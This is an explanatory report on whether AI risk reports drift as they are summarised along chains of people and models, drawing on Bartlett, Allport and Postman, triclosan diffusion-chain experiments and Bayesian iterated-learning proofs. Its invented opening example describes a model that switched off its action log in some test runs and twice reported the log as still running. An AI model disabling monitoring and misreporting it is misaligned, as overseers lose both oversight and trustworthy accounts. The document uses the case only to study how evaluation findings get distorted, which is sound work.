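# Do AI risk reports drift as they are passed along? Evidence from message chains, language models and institutions

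## The question and the method of passing messages along a chain

An AI risk report describes the dangers of an AI system and may be written by people or by another AI. It usually starts with a tester, either at the company that built the system or at an outside evaluation group, who runs trials on the system and writes down what it did. A team lead shortens that account for a manager, staff shorten it again for an executive, and some version may go on to a regulator, a legislator's office or a newspaper. Laws now prescribe parts of this route. The people who can delay a release or write a rule therefore tend to read a summary of a summary. The question is whether each writer's small changes cancel out or add up and, if they add up, whether they make the warning stronger or weaker.

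In a *relay chain*, each person or model receives a message only from the one before and passes on its own version. Researchers also call this a transmission chain or diffusion chain. Each act of receiving a message and passing it on is a *link*. Here is an invented chain with three links.

| Writer | Message | Original pieces left | Negative ÷ (negative + positive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | In 6 of 200 runs the model switched off a log of its actions. In two of those six it then reported that the log was running. It left the log alone in the other 194 runs. It never touched the log when its instructions forbade that. All six bad runs used a prompt to finish the task at any cost. We had only an early version of the model. | 6 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
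| Team lead | The model switched off its log in 3% of runs. Twice it misreported this. It left the log alone in the rest. The prompt in the bad runs was unusually pushy. | 4 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Executive's staff | The model switched off its log in 3% of tests and misreported it. | 2 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| Regulator's analyst | The company's model disables safety monitoring and conceals it. | 2 | 2/2 = 1.00 |

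Someone who complains that this message "drifted" could mean any of four things, and each needs its own measurement. The *content* of a message is the set of separate pieces of information in it, which a researcher can count. A *loss* is a piece that drops out at a link. The team lead lost two of the evaluator's six pieces. A *distortion* is a piece that survives in altered form. The model misreported the log in two runs, but the executive's staff wrote as though it did so every time. At the next link, a log of actions became "safety monitoring".

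The complaint could also be that the message's *signal* has changed, meaning its overall tilt towards alarm or reassurance. The last column of the table measures signal, ignoring neutral statements. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, developed these measures of content, distortion and signal for an experiment on how people pass on the risks of triclosan, an antibacterial agent. Signal is measured separately because it can change while every statement stays true. The team lead wrote nothing false, but the signal rose from 0.50 to 0.67 because they left out one reassuring statement and no alarming ones.

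Two chains that begin with the same document may end with different messages. Suppose the evaluator's report also reached the company's board through other people, as "The model left its log alone in 97% of runs and never touched it when told not to." That message has a signal of 0, while the regulator's has a signal of 1. *Polarisation* means that chains or groups end further apart, or at more extreme positions, than they began.

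*Drift* in the strict sense is change in content or signal that builds up over several links, so one bad summary does not count. *Amplification* is drift that makes the tilt at the end of a chain larger than the tilt any single link adds. In the table, the whole chain adds 0.50 to the signal, while no single link adds more than 0.33. *Attenuation* is the opposite, a weakening of the warning, as in the board's version.

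The evaluator's last two sentences are *caveats*, statements that limit a claim, such as a hedge, a condition of the test or a margin of error. Neither reached the executive. Such caveats are neutral about whether the model is safe or dangerous, so a chain can lose all of them without changing the signal. Doubt does seem to be lost easily when people repeat a claim. *heard it through the grapevine*, in Management Issues, reports on four experiments led by the marketing researcher David Dubois. In one, a chain of consumers passed along the claim that a restaurant was putting worm meat in its burgers. People passed on the rumour without their uncertainty about it. People also tend to misreport a rumour's source, repeating one that came from a friend of a friend as coming from a friend.

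### Bartlett's stories and drawings

The standard way to study relay chains is *serial reproduction*, in which each participant reproduces the previous participant's version. Psychologists usually credit the method to Frederic Bartlett of Cambridge, who published *Remembering* in 1932. However, Tamotsu Shibutani's encyclopedia entry *Rumor* traces chain experiments back to William Stern in 1902. Bartlett said that the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave him the idea by mentioning "Russian Scandal", a parlour game much like telephone.

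*A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction* (Xu and Griffiths, 2010) describes the procedure. A participant studies a story, a joke or a picture and then reconstructs it from memory, and the next participant sees only that reconstruction. Bartlett's best-known material was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale. Two young men go to a river to hunt seals, and a war party in canoes takes one of them to a fight. He hears that he has been hit but feels no pain, and decides that his companions are ghosts. He goes home, tells everyone what happened, and dies at sunrise as something black comes out of his mouth. Bartlett's English participants dropped many of the supernatural details or replaced them with things familiar from English life. Another of his chains began with an Egyptian hieroglyph that resembles an owl, which had become a cat by the end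 of the chain, after each person redrew the previous person's drawing from memory.

Bartlett also used ordinary texts, including descriptions of sporting events. *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) reports that, across the materials, he found that the text became much shorter, kept its gist but lost its details, and grew more consistent with what the participants already knew. He concluded that people seldom store a copy of a text, but keep an impression and rebuild the rest around existing knowledge, which he described in terms of "schemas". Researchers now more often use the term *prior* for what a person or model expects before reading the message. When everyone in a chain has the same prior, each reconstruction shifts the message in the same direction. According to *Agents Cannot Hand Over What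 They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), models of the process predict that what survives "drifts toward what the learners already expect and away from the evidence". Researchers now also run such chains with language models as the links.

The owl and cat example does not establish a direction, because a single chain can wander. Modern experimenters therefore send the same material down several chains in parallel. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) reviews work on copying errors that shows why. People in separate chains resized an image of a stone handaxe to match the previous person's as exactly as they could. They made errors of about 3%, too small to see. The model behind the experiment predicts that such errors leave the average size across chains unchanged while individual chains spread further apart,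 and the spread did grow as predicted. Evidence of a bias would therefore be chains that move, on average, in the same direction, not chains that merely end far apart.

### Rumours in the laboratory

Gordon Allport and Leo Postman ran the next large set of experiments, on rumour, and described them in a paper in 1945 and a book in 1947. Schramm (1960) reprinted the paper in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*. They projected a busy picture, such as a battle or a scene in a subway car, onto a screen in front of an audience. Someone described about twenty details of the picture to a participant who could not see the screen. That participant told a second, who told a third, and so on through six or seven people, while the audience compared each version with the picture. More than forty groups took part, including students, soldiers, hospital patients and police officials.

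In the eleven experiments behind Allport and Postman's main curve, about 70% of the details disappeared within five or six retellings, although hardly any time passed between hearing and telling. They called this shortening *levelling*. The loss was fastest at first and then slowed. The last two versions in a series resembled each other more than any earlier pair, because a short, blunt statement is easy to repeat by rote. The end of a chain therefore looks more trustworthy than it is, since the versions have stopped changing only because so little is left to change.

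*Sharpening* accompanies levelling and makes the surviving details more prominent. Odd words survived (one series carried "remonstrating" from beginning to end), and so did labels placed at the start, such as "This is a battle scene". One large figure in a picture became four figures. Sharpening also includes added explanations. One participant, given a badly garbled account of the subway scene, supposed that there must have been an accident, and people further down the chain accepted the accident as part of the story. This may be the most worrying of these changes for a chain of official summaries, because only the person who made the guess knew it was one.

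Their third term, *assimilation*, covers changes that fit the message to the listener's habits, interests and expectations. Participants reported that a Red Cross truck carried medical supplies when the picture showed explosives, moved a drugstore from the middle of a block to the corner, and turned kilometres into miles. In the most notorious case, the picture showed a white man holding a razor while arguing with a Black man. In more than half of the experiments with it, the razor had moved to the Black man's hand by the final report. Allport and Postman thought this shift might reflect hatred, or merely a stereotype that people repeated without thinking. The direction of the change depended on who was in the chain. Black participants almost always avoided mentioning anyone's colour, and a group of police officers produced a story centred on the policeman and partial to him.

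*Effects of racial stereotypes on eyewitness performance* (Treadway and McCloskey, 1989) found that the literature on eyewitness testimony had itself described the razor study inaccurately and cited it as proof that stereotypes make witnesses misperceive or misremember events. The people in Allport and Postman's chains were not witnesses, because they had only heard the picture described.

### How well the findings have held up

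The loss of content is among the most solid results in this field. Mesoudi and Whiten report that chain experiments in the two decades after Bartlett largely agreed with him, as did a later wave with better controls. *Bartlett revisited* (2014) tested a comparison that Bartlett had made only informally, between serial reproduction and repeated reproduction, where one person recalls the same material several times. It used lists of words that all relate to a word missing from the list, a standard way to provoke false memories. People who kept recalling their own list retained its words, whereas lists that passed from person to person shrank markedly. The missing word was falsely recalled at a steady rate in both conditions, so its *share* of what people recalled rose along the chain even though they weren't inventing more. Loss alone can therefore shift the balance of a message a good deal,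 as it does in the team lead's summary in the table.

Evidence for the direction of change is weaker, at least for drawings. In Bartlett's second famous series, "portrait d'homme", an ambiguous figure turns step by step into a plain face. Carbon and Albrecht (2012), in *Bartlett's schema theory*, first confirmed that the published drawings do this, with raters scoring the first reproduction at 3.0 out of 7 for likeness to a face and the sixth at 6.6. They then tried five times to reproduce the effect and failed each time. In the largest attempt, with 177 students and six starting pictures, the average likeness to a face fell from 4.0 to 3.3. Few of those students copied the caption, which might have mattered, but no trend appeared in a further experiment where most did and the instructions were to draw "the face seen before". The last two experiments add little because they had only six and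 two participants. Even without them, the series seems to be an illustration of Bartlett's idea rather than a typical result. The owl that became a cat is also a single chain, so it deserves the same caution.

Experiments with verbal material have done better. Mesoudi and Whiten note that stories about men and women gradually converge on gender stereotypes as they pass along a chain, and Derex and colleagues list other biases that experimenters have found in written stories, including one that favours negative information over positive. Chain length matters because this convergence takes time. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* describes an experiment in which people at the first two links still reproduced details that contradicted the stereotype. Yet chains usually have only three links. *From Storytelling to Facebook*, which ran 360 chains of three people each, treats that length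 as enough to reveal which kinds of content have an advantage. It may well be, but it may still be too short to show where a chain settles.

Bartlett's theory implies that material which fits what people already know should survive retelling fairly well, a narrower claim than the one textbooks often cite him for, that memory is simply unreliable. His own data did not always support this. When young men who followed cricket passed along a report of a match, it ended up with almost every possible error. A later experiment tested the idea more fairly by sending two stories down sixteen chains of five students: "The War of the Ghosts" and "The Vanishing Hitchhiker", an urban legend already shaped by decades of retelling. Half the chains wrote as if for a police officer and half as if for a friend. Averaged over the chain, 24% of the legend's details survived, against 21% for the other story,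 and 25% survived in writing for the police officer, against 20% for the friend.

Both effects are in the direction Bartlett's theory predicts, but they are modest, and the two stories decayed at a similar rate. The strict instruction improved recall of the legend but did little for the ghost story, and its advantage in details had disappeared by the fourth retelling. For a reader outside the field, a finding about an AI system's behaviour will often be more like the ghost story than the legend.

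The laboratory findings fit real rumours least well. Allport and Postman listed five ways their experiments differed from everyday life: the audience, the instruction to be accurate, the ban on questions, the short delay and the lack of any personal stake. They argued that all of these except the ban on questions made their participants more accurate, so rumours outside the laboratory should be distorted more. Several field studies found otherwise. In *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, Schachter and Burdick (1955) planted a rumour in a girls' school linking students whom the principal had removed from class to some missing examination papers, and found no distortion. Shibutani recounts that Theodore Caplow, in the South Pacific during the Second World War, observed that many soldiers' rumours became more accurate as they spread. The men checked what they heard, dropped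 details that officials denied, and stopped listening to comrades who had proved unreliable.

These people were not strictly in a relay chain, because they could ask questions, hear the same thing from several sources and compare. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) makes the general point that the outcome depends on how the contributors are connected as well as on what each of them is like. Allport and Postman had anticipated this exception. They wrote that when a report proves trustworthy, people along the way have usually had secure evidence to check it against, such as a morning newspaper. For a written report, the equivalent is *source access*, the ability of someone later in the chain to read the original document. The regulator's analyst in the invented example may have it. Serial reproduction experiments remove it by design, so they measure what happens when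 nobody goes back to the evaluator's six sentences, whether or not they could.

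## Risk information passed along chains of people

People who study public fears have long suspected that a message's tilt towards alarm or reassurance grows as the message travels. Roger Kasperson and colleagues gave this idea its standard form in 1988, in the *social amplification of risk* framework. They described information about a hazard passing through a series of stations, which can be people, media outlets or institutions. Each station may strengthen or weaken the warning, often by passing on a small, one-sided part of what it received. This "amplification" can happen at a single station, so the term is broader than drift that builds up over several links. Risk researchers adopted the framework widely, but Moussaïd and colleagues noted in 2015 that few had tested it. Their triclosan experiment was, by their account, the first to follow information about a risk along a laboratory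 chain.

### Fifteen chains of conversation about triclosan

In April 2013 the team invited twelve people to each of fifteen sessions and paid them 15 euros each. Because some people were absent, the chains had between seven and twelve people, and the analysis covers only the first ten in each. The first person in each chain had eighteen minutes to read six articles, all from the first page of Google results for "Triclosan". *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* (Popovic, Bentele and colleagues, 2020), which reused the articles, lists their sources as Wikipedia, a German news magazine, Greenpeace, the German environment agency, a cosmetics trade association and a Canadian environmental group.

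The experimenters then switched off the computer and brought in the second person, and the two talked about triclosan for as long as they liked. The second person then talked to a third, and so on down the chain. Listeners could ask questions, which Allport and Postman had forbidden in their rumour chains, but only the first person saw the articles.

Working from transcripts, the researchers listed 61 pieces of information that came up in at least one of the fifteen chains. For each conversation, they recorded which pieces the speaker mentioned and which had changed since the previous conversation. In one chain, which they present as typical, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces. Of these, 13 reached the second position and 3 reached the end, all 3 of them distorted. People along the way added 7 pieces, 2 of which also reached the end, so the final message contained 5 pieces.

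Across all the chains, people were most likely to drop a piece of information at the first two positions. After that, the chance of losing it settled at about 0.2 per link. Side effects, personal anecdotes and products that contain triclosan showed no clear difference in how often they were lost.

A loss of 0.2 at each link compounds. If a piece has a 0.8 chance of surviving each link, its chance of surviving four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.41, and its chance of surviving ten is 0.11. About half the content is gone after three links. These figures are optimistic because they leave out the heavier losses at the start. In the typical chain, 17 of the 30 pieces disappeared at the first link.

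The same arithmetic applies to caveats. Suppose a claim and its caveat each have a 0.2 chance of being lost at every link, independently of each other. After four links, the claim survives in 41% of chains, with its caveat in 17% and without it in 24%. A reader at the end who receives the claim will therefore probably receive it without the caveat, even if nobody in the chain drops caveats more readily than claims. Real writers may keep more caveats than this, since a caveat in the same sentence as its claim may be passed on with it, or fewer, if caveats are the first thing they cut. The triclosan researchers did not code caveats separately, so their data cannot show whether writers keep more or fewer.

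The chains also lost different things. For every pair of chains, the researchers calculated the share of pieces in one that were missing from the other at the same position. This share averaged 0.53 among first speakers, who had all read the same six articles, and 0.87 at the tenth position. By then, one chain focused on Greenpeace protests, another on breast-feeding and a third on environmental damage. If three officials were at the ends of these chains, they might not realise that their briefings came from the same articles.

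### Reassurance fades faster than alarm

To measure the signal, two coders marked every sentence by the better-informed speaker in each conversation as negative, positive or neutral about triclosan. Both negative and positive statements became rarer as the messages got shorter, but the positive ones declined faster. Moussaïd and colleagues' fitted curves imply that the tenth speaker made about 24% as many negative statements as the first, and 11% as many positive ones. If the first speaker had made equal numbers of each, the signal would have risen from 0.50 to about 0.69 by the tenth speaker.

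However, the six articles that started the chains were already mostly negative. Popovic and colleagues coded about four negative sentences for every positive one and put the signal at 0.81. The experiment therefore shows that people made an alarming message more alarming, but it doesn't show what they would have done with a neutral or reassuring one.

The researchers compared how many negative and positive statements each person received with how many they passed on. Most people kept more of the negative statements than of the positive ones, some did the reverse, and some treated the two about equally. People who considered triclosan more dangerous tended to make the message more negative, but the correlation was only 0.25. That accounts for roughly 6% of the variation between people, so a person's opinion is a poor predictor of how they will change a message.

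This correlation also relies on the concern that people reported after their conversations, and talking at length about cancer in mice might itself have made them more worried. Popovic and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people how concerned they were before they had read anything. Their answers had a correlation of 0.29 with the signal of the messages they went on to write. The bias is weak, but it has now been found twice.

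Listeners' concern also changed, by 0.19 on average, up or down, on a scale from 0 to 1. It tended to move towards the signal of the message they had heard. Moussaïd and colleagues estimated that listeners close 45% of the gap between their prior concern and the message's signal, which is an *influence factor* of 0.45. Somebody whose concern starts at 0.40 and who hears a message with a signal of 0.80 would therefore end at 0.58.

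This estimate is unreliable. The researchers related the change in a listener's concern to the gap between the message and that listener's prior concern. Both quantities subtract the same prior concern, so an error in measuring it pushes both in the same direction. Even if the message, the prior concern and the later concern were unrelated and had equal spread, this method would produce an apparent influence factor of 0.5. The influence is probably still real. Popovic and colleagues calculated the factor from group averages, which largely avoids the problem, and got 0.43 for their control group.

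### What the simulation adds

Real conversations vary so much that the growth of a bias is hard to follow in fifteen chains, so Moussaïd and colleagues also simulated the process. Each simulated person starts with a prior concern between 0 and 1, receives a message made of positive and negative statements, and updates:

new concern = prior concern + *s* × (signal − prior concern)

Here *s* is the influence factor. The person then alters the message slightly and passes it on. With a probability equal to their new concern, they add one negative statement; otherwise they remove one. For positive statements the probabilities are reversed, so a worried person usually removes one.

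The freely available manuscript has these two probabilities swapped, which would make worried speakers add reassurance. This must be a mistake, because a chain of people with the maximum concern of 1 would then end up passing on an entirely positive message, whereas the researchers report that the message in such a chain comes to match the group's worry. The rule given in the previous paragraph produces the behaviour they describe.

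For example, a person might have a prior concern of 0.65, the average in the experiment, and an influence factor of 0.5. If they receive ten negative and ten positive statements, the signal is 0.50 and their new concern is 0.65 + 0.5 × (0.50 − 0.65) = 0.575. The message has calmed them a little, but they are still more worried than not, so they add a negative statement with probability 0.575 and remove one with probability 0.425. On average they pass on 10.15 negative statements and 9.85 positive ones, which raises the signal from 0.50 to 0.5075.

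Nobody would notice a change that small. But the next person hears a slightly worse message, ends up slightly more worried and pushes slightly harder. If everybody in the chain has the same prior concern of 0.65, following the averages and ignoring chance gives this:

| Links | Negative statements | Positive statements | Signal | Concern of the next listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
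| 1 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 11.9 | 8.1 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

This is amplification in the strict sense. Each link adds at most about 0.03 to the signal, but the whole chain adds 0.50. The people at the end are more worried than anyone was at the beginning, which is what the researchers mean by small biases becoming more extreme.

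The starting message does not reliably determine where the chain ends. With these numbers, any message with a signal above 0.35 leaves the listener's concern above 0.5, so on average the chain moves it towards alarm. For example, a group with a prior concern of 0.65 would usually turn a mildly reassuring message, with eight negative and twelve positive statements (a signal of 0.40), into a warning. In the simulations, a neutral message in a neutral group could also end at either extreme, because a few chance changes early on could push it either way.

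These extreme end states come from the simulation alone. The strongly positive or negative messages appear in simulated chains of fifty, while the longest chain of real people analysed had ten members. The experiment also had no chains of like-minded people, and every chain began with the same six articles. The researchers tested the model against their data and found no significant difference between the simulated and observed signals at the tenth position (p = 0.57) or between the simulated and observed levels of concern (p = 0.08). However, only ten of the fifteen chains had a tenth person, and a test on so few cases would miss quite large differences. The difference in levels of concern was also close to significant.

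The extremes also depend heavily on how the simulated speakers behave. On average, a speaker with a concern of 0.6 makes every message more negative, even one that is already more alarming than their own view. Yet Moussaïd and colleagues report that their participants altered the message "to make it closer to their initial judgment". People who did that would tone down a message more alarming than their own opinion, and a chain of them would settle somewhere in the middle. A correlation of 0.25 between concern and filtering doesn't distinguish between these two behaviours.

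The figure of 0.65 for prior concern is also doubtful. Almost nobody in the experiment had heard of triclosan, so the researchers asked instead about chemicals in food and cosmetics. Popovic and colleagues later told people that triclosan was a chemical in everyday products and asked about it directly. The answers averaged 0.30 and correlated at 0.57 with concern about chemicals in general. The two experiments worded the question differently (how dangerous, how concerned), so the averages aren't strictly comparable. The gap still matters, because if a person with a prior concern of 0.30 receives ten statements of each kind, their new concern is 0.40, and the simulated chain moves toward reassurance instead of alarm.

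An overstated prior might also explain an oddity in the 2015 results. The line fitted to changes in concern has a constant of −0.14, meaning that people became less worried after hearing a message exactly as alarming as their supposed prior. The line would have this constant if the indirect question overstated their real concern about triclosan by about 0.25. The simulation leaves the constant out.

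### When someone in the chain sees the originals

In the triclosan chains, none of the later speakers could check the original articles. Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, let some people in the middle of a chain do so. They recruited 154 people, mostly in their early twenties, through the universities of Warwick and Luxembourg. They chose nuclear power as the topic for seven chains because it is a *dread risk*, the psychologists' term for a danger that seems uncontrollable, involuntary and catastrophic. The other seven chains discussed food additives, chosen as a less dreaded risk.

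The first person in each chain read four documents and wrote a message for the next. Unlike the triclosan articles, the documents were balanced, with 21 positive and 21 negative statements on each topic. The next four people each read only the message before theirs and wrote a new one. The chain then split into two branches. The sixth person in one branch received only the fifth person's message, while the sixth person in the other also received the four original documents. Each branch continued for two more people.

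These chains lost content faster than the spoken ones, even though everyone could reread the message before writing their own. A statement disappeared at 37% of links in the nuclear chains and 35% in the food additive chains. The comparison with the spoken chains is rough because Jagiello and Hills counted statements, while the triclosan researchers counted coded pieces of information.

| Topic | Loss per link | Left after 4 links | Left after 10 links |
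|---|---|---|---|
| Triclosan, after the first two positions | 0.20 | 41% | 11% |
| Food additives | 0.35 | 18% | 1% |
| Nuclear power | 0.37 | 16% | 1% |

The messages did not simply wither, because people also added new statements at a similar rate. Their contents turned over.

The messages also became more negative. Across both topics, negative statements made up a significantly larger share from the fifth position onwards than in the first four. When the topics were tested separately, the rise was significant for nuclear power but not for food additives. Jagiello and Hills conclude that dread speeds up the drift, but their results don't support this, because their direct test of whether the two topics changed differently along the chain found no significant difference (p = 0.62). There is better evidence that the nuclear chains were more negative overall, with 74% of their tilted statements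 negative, compared with 65% in the food additive chains. The tests are also somewhat too likely to find an effect, because they treat the 154 messages as independent although most of the writers had just read another message in the set.

People passed the message on much more accurately when they could see the original documents. Among those sixth in their chain, people who had only the message distorted 61% of its statements, while those who also had the documents distorted 20%. The second group also added far more new material to their messages, as expected, since they had four articles to draw on.

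In the nuclear chains, the messages from informed sixth people were not significantly less negative than those from uninformed ones. This is weak evidence that the balanced documents made little difference, because the test compared only seven messages with seven and could easily miss a moderate improvement. Comparing the informed sixth people with the first people is more informative. Both read the same balanced documents, and apart from their position in the chain, they differed only in that the sixth had also read a message from someone else. The sixth people still wrote significantly more negative messages (p = 0.004), so a short message from a stranger had skewed what they took from about 1,500 words of balanced text.

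Jagiello and Hills suspect that people give extra weight to a message from a peer and then read the documents to confirm it, but they did not test this. The result suggests that attaching the full document to a summary of an AI evaluation will correct many of the factual errors but may leave the summary's slant in place. Reading the document before the summary might work better, but the experiment did not vary the order.

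People who had rated their own knowledge of the subject higher beforehand passed on less negative messages. The message sent was about 3.6 points less negative for each 10 points of extra knowledge, and about 5.7 points more negative for each rise of 10 percentage points in the negativity of the message received. People who knew more also changed their own opinion less in response to an alarming message. The effect of knowledge on the messages was clear for food additives but not statistically significant for nuclear power. None of the participants had much expertise, and the most knowledgeable third rated themselves between 39 and 71 on a scale where 50 meant having read a book or several articles.

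The fitted equation suggests that a message becomes tilted quickly and then levels off before reaching the simulation's extreme end states. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone in a chain has a starting concern of 0.5 and a knowledge score of 0.3. If each person behaves as the equation predicts, a balanced message goes from 0.50 to 0.65 at the first link and to 0.73 at the second, then slows down and settles near 0.84. In the simulation, the message barely moves for ten links and then goes all the way to 1.00. However, the equation was fitted to eight positions, so it can't establish where a longer chain would end.

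### A single link under stress

The closest study to a replication of the triclosan experiment covers one link instead of ten, and involved two of the original three researchers. Popovic and colleagues tested whether stress changes how people pass on information about a risk. They put about half of their participants through a standard stress test, which involved arguing for a job and then counting backwards in steps of 17 in front of two expressionless interviewers in white coats. The rest did a milder version with no audience. Everyone then read the six triclosan articles and had 17 minutes to write a message informing another participant about the chemical. The analysis included 141 people.

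Stressed people spread less alarm than the control group, with negative sentences making up 37% of their messages against 43%. The articles also raised their concern less, by 11 points out of 100 compared with 23 for the control group. Their influence factor was 0.23, about half the control group's 0.43. The link between people's initial opinion and the slant of their message was about as strong in both groups.

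Going through something stressful and feeling stressed were associated with different responses. The more a participant's cortisol, a stress hormone, rose, the less their concern about triclosan increased. But people who reported feeling more stressed were also more concerned about triclosan, and those who felt stressed on arrival wrote more negative messages. The researchers add that their stressor was unrelated to triclosan, and that stress caused by the threat itself might have the opposite effect. These results are therefore not enough to conclude that a safety team under pressure will play down its own findings.

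The control group's messages had a larger share of negative sentences than the articles did (43% against 36%), but also a larger share of positive ones (13% against 9%), because people dropped neutral material. Calculated from these averages, the signal was about 0.77 in the control group and 0.73 in the stressed group, both slightly below the 0.81 of the articles. A summary can therefore have a larger share of alarming sentences than its source while its balance shifts slightly towards reassurance. The first link did not amplify the signal in this experiment, so if the drift in the triclosan chains is typical, it must come from later links or from some feature of conversation that writing lacks.

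### Impressions outlast facts

In all these experiments, the overall impression survives better than the details. Breithaupt, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game*, found the same for surprise, a quality unrelated to danger. They wrote three short stories with seven alternative endings each, ranging from dull to very surprising, and sent them down 285 chains of three people. Other participants rated how surprising each version was.

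After three retellings, the stories had lost 77% of their length and kept only about a quarter of their details, but they remained about as surprising. Surprise ratings of the original and final versions had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.93, depending on the story, and there was no sign that surprising endings became less surprising or dull ones more so.

The surprising event had disappeared from 31% of final versions. In one story, a student finds a love letter from his teacher containing the answers to an exam. By the third retelling in one chain, the letter had gone and the student had panicked and stolen the answer sheet. Readers rated the original ending 6.1 out of 7 for surprise and the new version 5.9. Breithaupt and colleagues suggest that people try to make their audience as surprised as they were, and invent whatever they need to do so. The match in this example was unusually close.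 Across all the versions that had lost the original event, the correlation with the original surprise was much weaker, at between 0.15 and 0.46, and for one of the three stories there was no clear evidence that any surprise had survived.

Someone far down the chain may be as worried about a risk as the evaluator was, but give a reason the evaluator never gave. Readers therefore can't infer the evaluator's evidence from how worried that person sounds.

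The paper's review of earlier research also contains a small distortion. It describes the triclosan study as one in which people amplified "risk warnings in medical labels", but that study used web articles.

### How far these results reach

The participants in the experiments on risk messages were lay volunteers, many of them students, who would not be held responsible for the message afterwards and had no professional reason to preserve a margin of error. Since greater knowledge was associated with less negative messages, a chain of engineers might drift less, or might share a different bias. The experiments also had few chains. Ten conversations with a tenth participant and seven chains per topic are enough to detect a strong general tendency, but not to estimate its size well.

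The measure of signal is also crude. It counts "the suspected harm was in mice" and "this causes cancer" as one negative statement each, so a message can become much more frightening, or lose its most serious finding, without any change in its signal.

Reassurance can spread faster than alarm. In the experiment reported in *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*, people in a network could tell their neighbours that they were safe or in danger, without knowing whether a simulated disaster was coming. "Safe" signals spread significantly faster than "danger" signals. Whether a signal was true made no meaningful difference to its speed, so false reassurance spread faster than true warnings. The experiment only loosely resembles a relay chain, because a person could hear from several neighbours and the signals had no detail to lose. But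 it shows that warnings can weaken among ordinary people even when no bureaucracy is involved.

In *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, people played several rounds of a game. When a disaster was coming, false "safe" signals reached more people than true warnings in the first round. With experience, warnings travelled further in later rounds, but people were still more likely to start a chain of reassurance than a chain of alarm.

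## Why a small shared bias can grow: the mathematics of chains

Bartlett's idea that people rebuild a message around what they already expect also has a mathematical form. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) proves that, in an idealised chain, a shared prior can have a small effect at each link and still determine the message by the end. The paper is about how languages change as each generation learns from the last, but the proof holds for any kind of message.

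In their model, each person reads a message and updates their prior by Bayes' rule. They multiply the prior probability of each possible conclusion by the probability that someone who held it would have written this message, then rescale the results to add up to 1. They then *sample* one conclusion, choosing it at random with chances equal to the updated probabilities, and write a new message based on it. Someone who is 70% convinced that a system is dangerous therefore writes as though it is dangerous 70% of the time. Griffiths and Kalish point out that people in learning experiments often match their choices to probabilities in this way.

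Suppose that everyone in a chain starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that an AI system is dangerous. Each person writes either "dangerous" or "safe", and the message matches what they think 90% of the time. Somebody who reads "dangerous" updates to (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 79%. Somebody who reads "safe" updates to 5%. Further down the chain, the probability that a reader concludes "dangerous" is:

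| Reader | First message was "dangerous" | First message was "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 79% | 5% |
| 2nd | 60% | 15% |
| 3rd | 48% | 21% |
| 5th | 36% | 27% |
| 10th | 30% | 30% |

By the tenth reader, the first message makes almost no difference, and belief has returned to the 30% that everyone started with before the first message.

The proof has two steps. First, suppose that at some link the probability of a person holding each conclusion *h* already equals the prior, P(*h*). Call the overall probability of their writing a particular message P(*d*). By Bayes' rule, the next person responds to that message by adopting conclusion *h* with probability P(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*d*). Adding this up over all possible messages gives the next person's overall probability of holding *h*:

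Σ P(*d*) × [P(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*d*)] = P(*h*) × Σ P(*d* | *h*) = P(*h*)

P(*d*) cancels, and the last sum equals 1 because a person who holds *h* must write some message. So once the conclusions match the prior, they keep matching it.

The second step is a standard result about Markov chains, sequences in which each state depends only on the one before. If any conclusion can eventually lead to any other, the chain approaches the same final distribution from every starting point. In the example, about 60% of the previous distance to the prior remains after each link. Griffiths and Kalish also explain the result without algebra: the first message is a single piece of information, but the prior affects every link.

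They use "prior" to mean anything that makes a conclusion easier to reach, including a limited memory. A language model's default level of certainty would count too.

The theorem describes where a long chain ends, but a chain of official summaries may have only four or five links, so it also matters how quickly the first message loses influence. If the messages in the example were wrong once in a thousand times instead of once in ten, the first message would take about 145 links to lose half its influence. If they were never wrong, its influence would last forever. Messages that nobody can misread are therefore fairly safe from drift in a short chain.

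### Ratings on a scale

Many messages about risk are a matter of degree. For a quantity on a scale, Xu and Griffiths showed that the same model reduces to one line:

next = (1 − λ) × prior mean + λ × current + noise

Here λ (lambda) is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a person gives to the message they received. It equals 1 / (1 + *v*), where *v* is the variance of the noise in the message divided by the variance of the prior. People have a low λ if they find messages unclear or hold firm expectations. A λ of 0.8 means the noise has a quarter of the prior's variance.

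Suppose an evaluator rates a risk at 60 out of 100, and everyone who passes the rating on has a prior mean of 30. The average rating over many such chains is:

| Links | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 58.5 | 54 | 49.8 |
| 4 | 54.4 | 42.3 | 35.7 |
| 10 | 48.0 | 33.2 | 30.5 |

When λ is 0.8, each link closes a fifth of the remaining gap between the rating and the prior, so four links close 59% of the original gap. The losses in the triclosan chains compound in the same way. Each link moves the rating by at most 6 points, but ten links together move it by almost 27.

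Here the drift weakens the warning because the prior mean is below the evaluator's rating. If the same people had a prior mean of 90, the rating would rise to 66, 77.7 and 86.8 after one, four and ten links. We therefore need to know what the people in the chain expected before we can use the model to predict the direction of drift.

Individual chains scatter around these averages. If the prior has a standard deviation of 10 and λ is 0.8, the ratings at the end of long chains have a standard deviation of about 11, so a single chain ending at 45 would not be evidence against a prior mean of 30.

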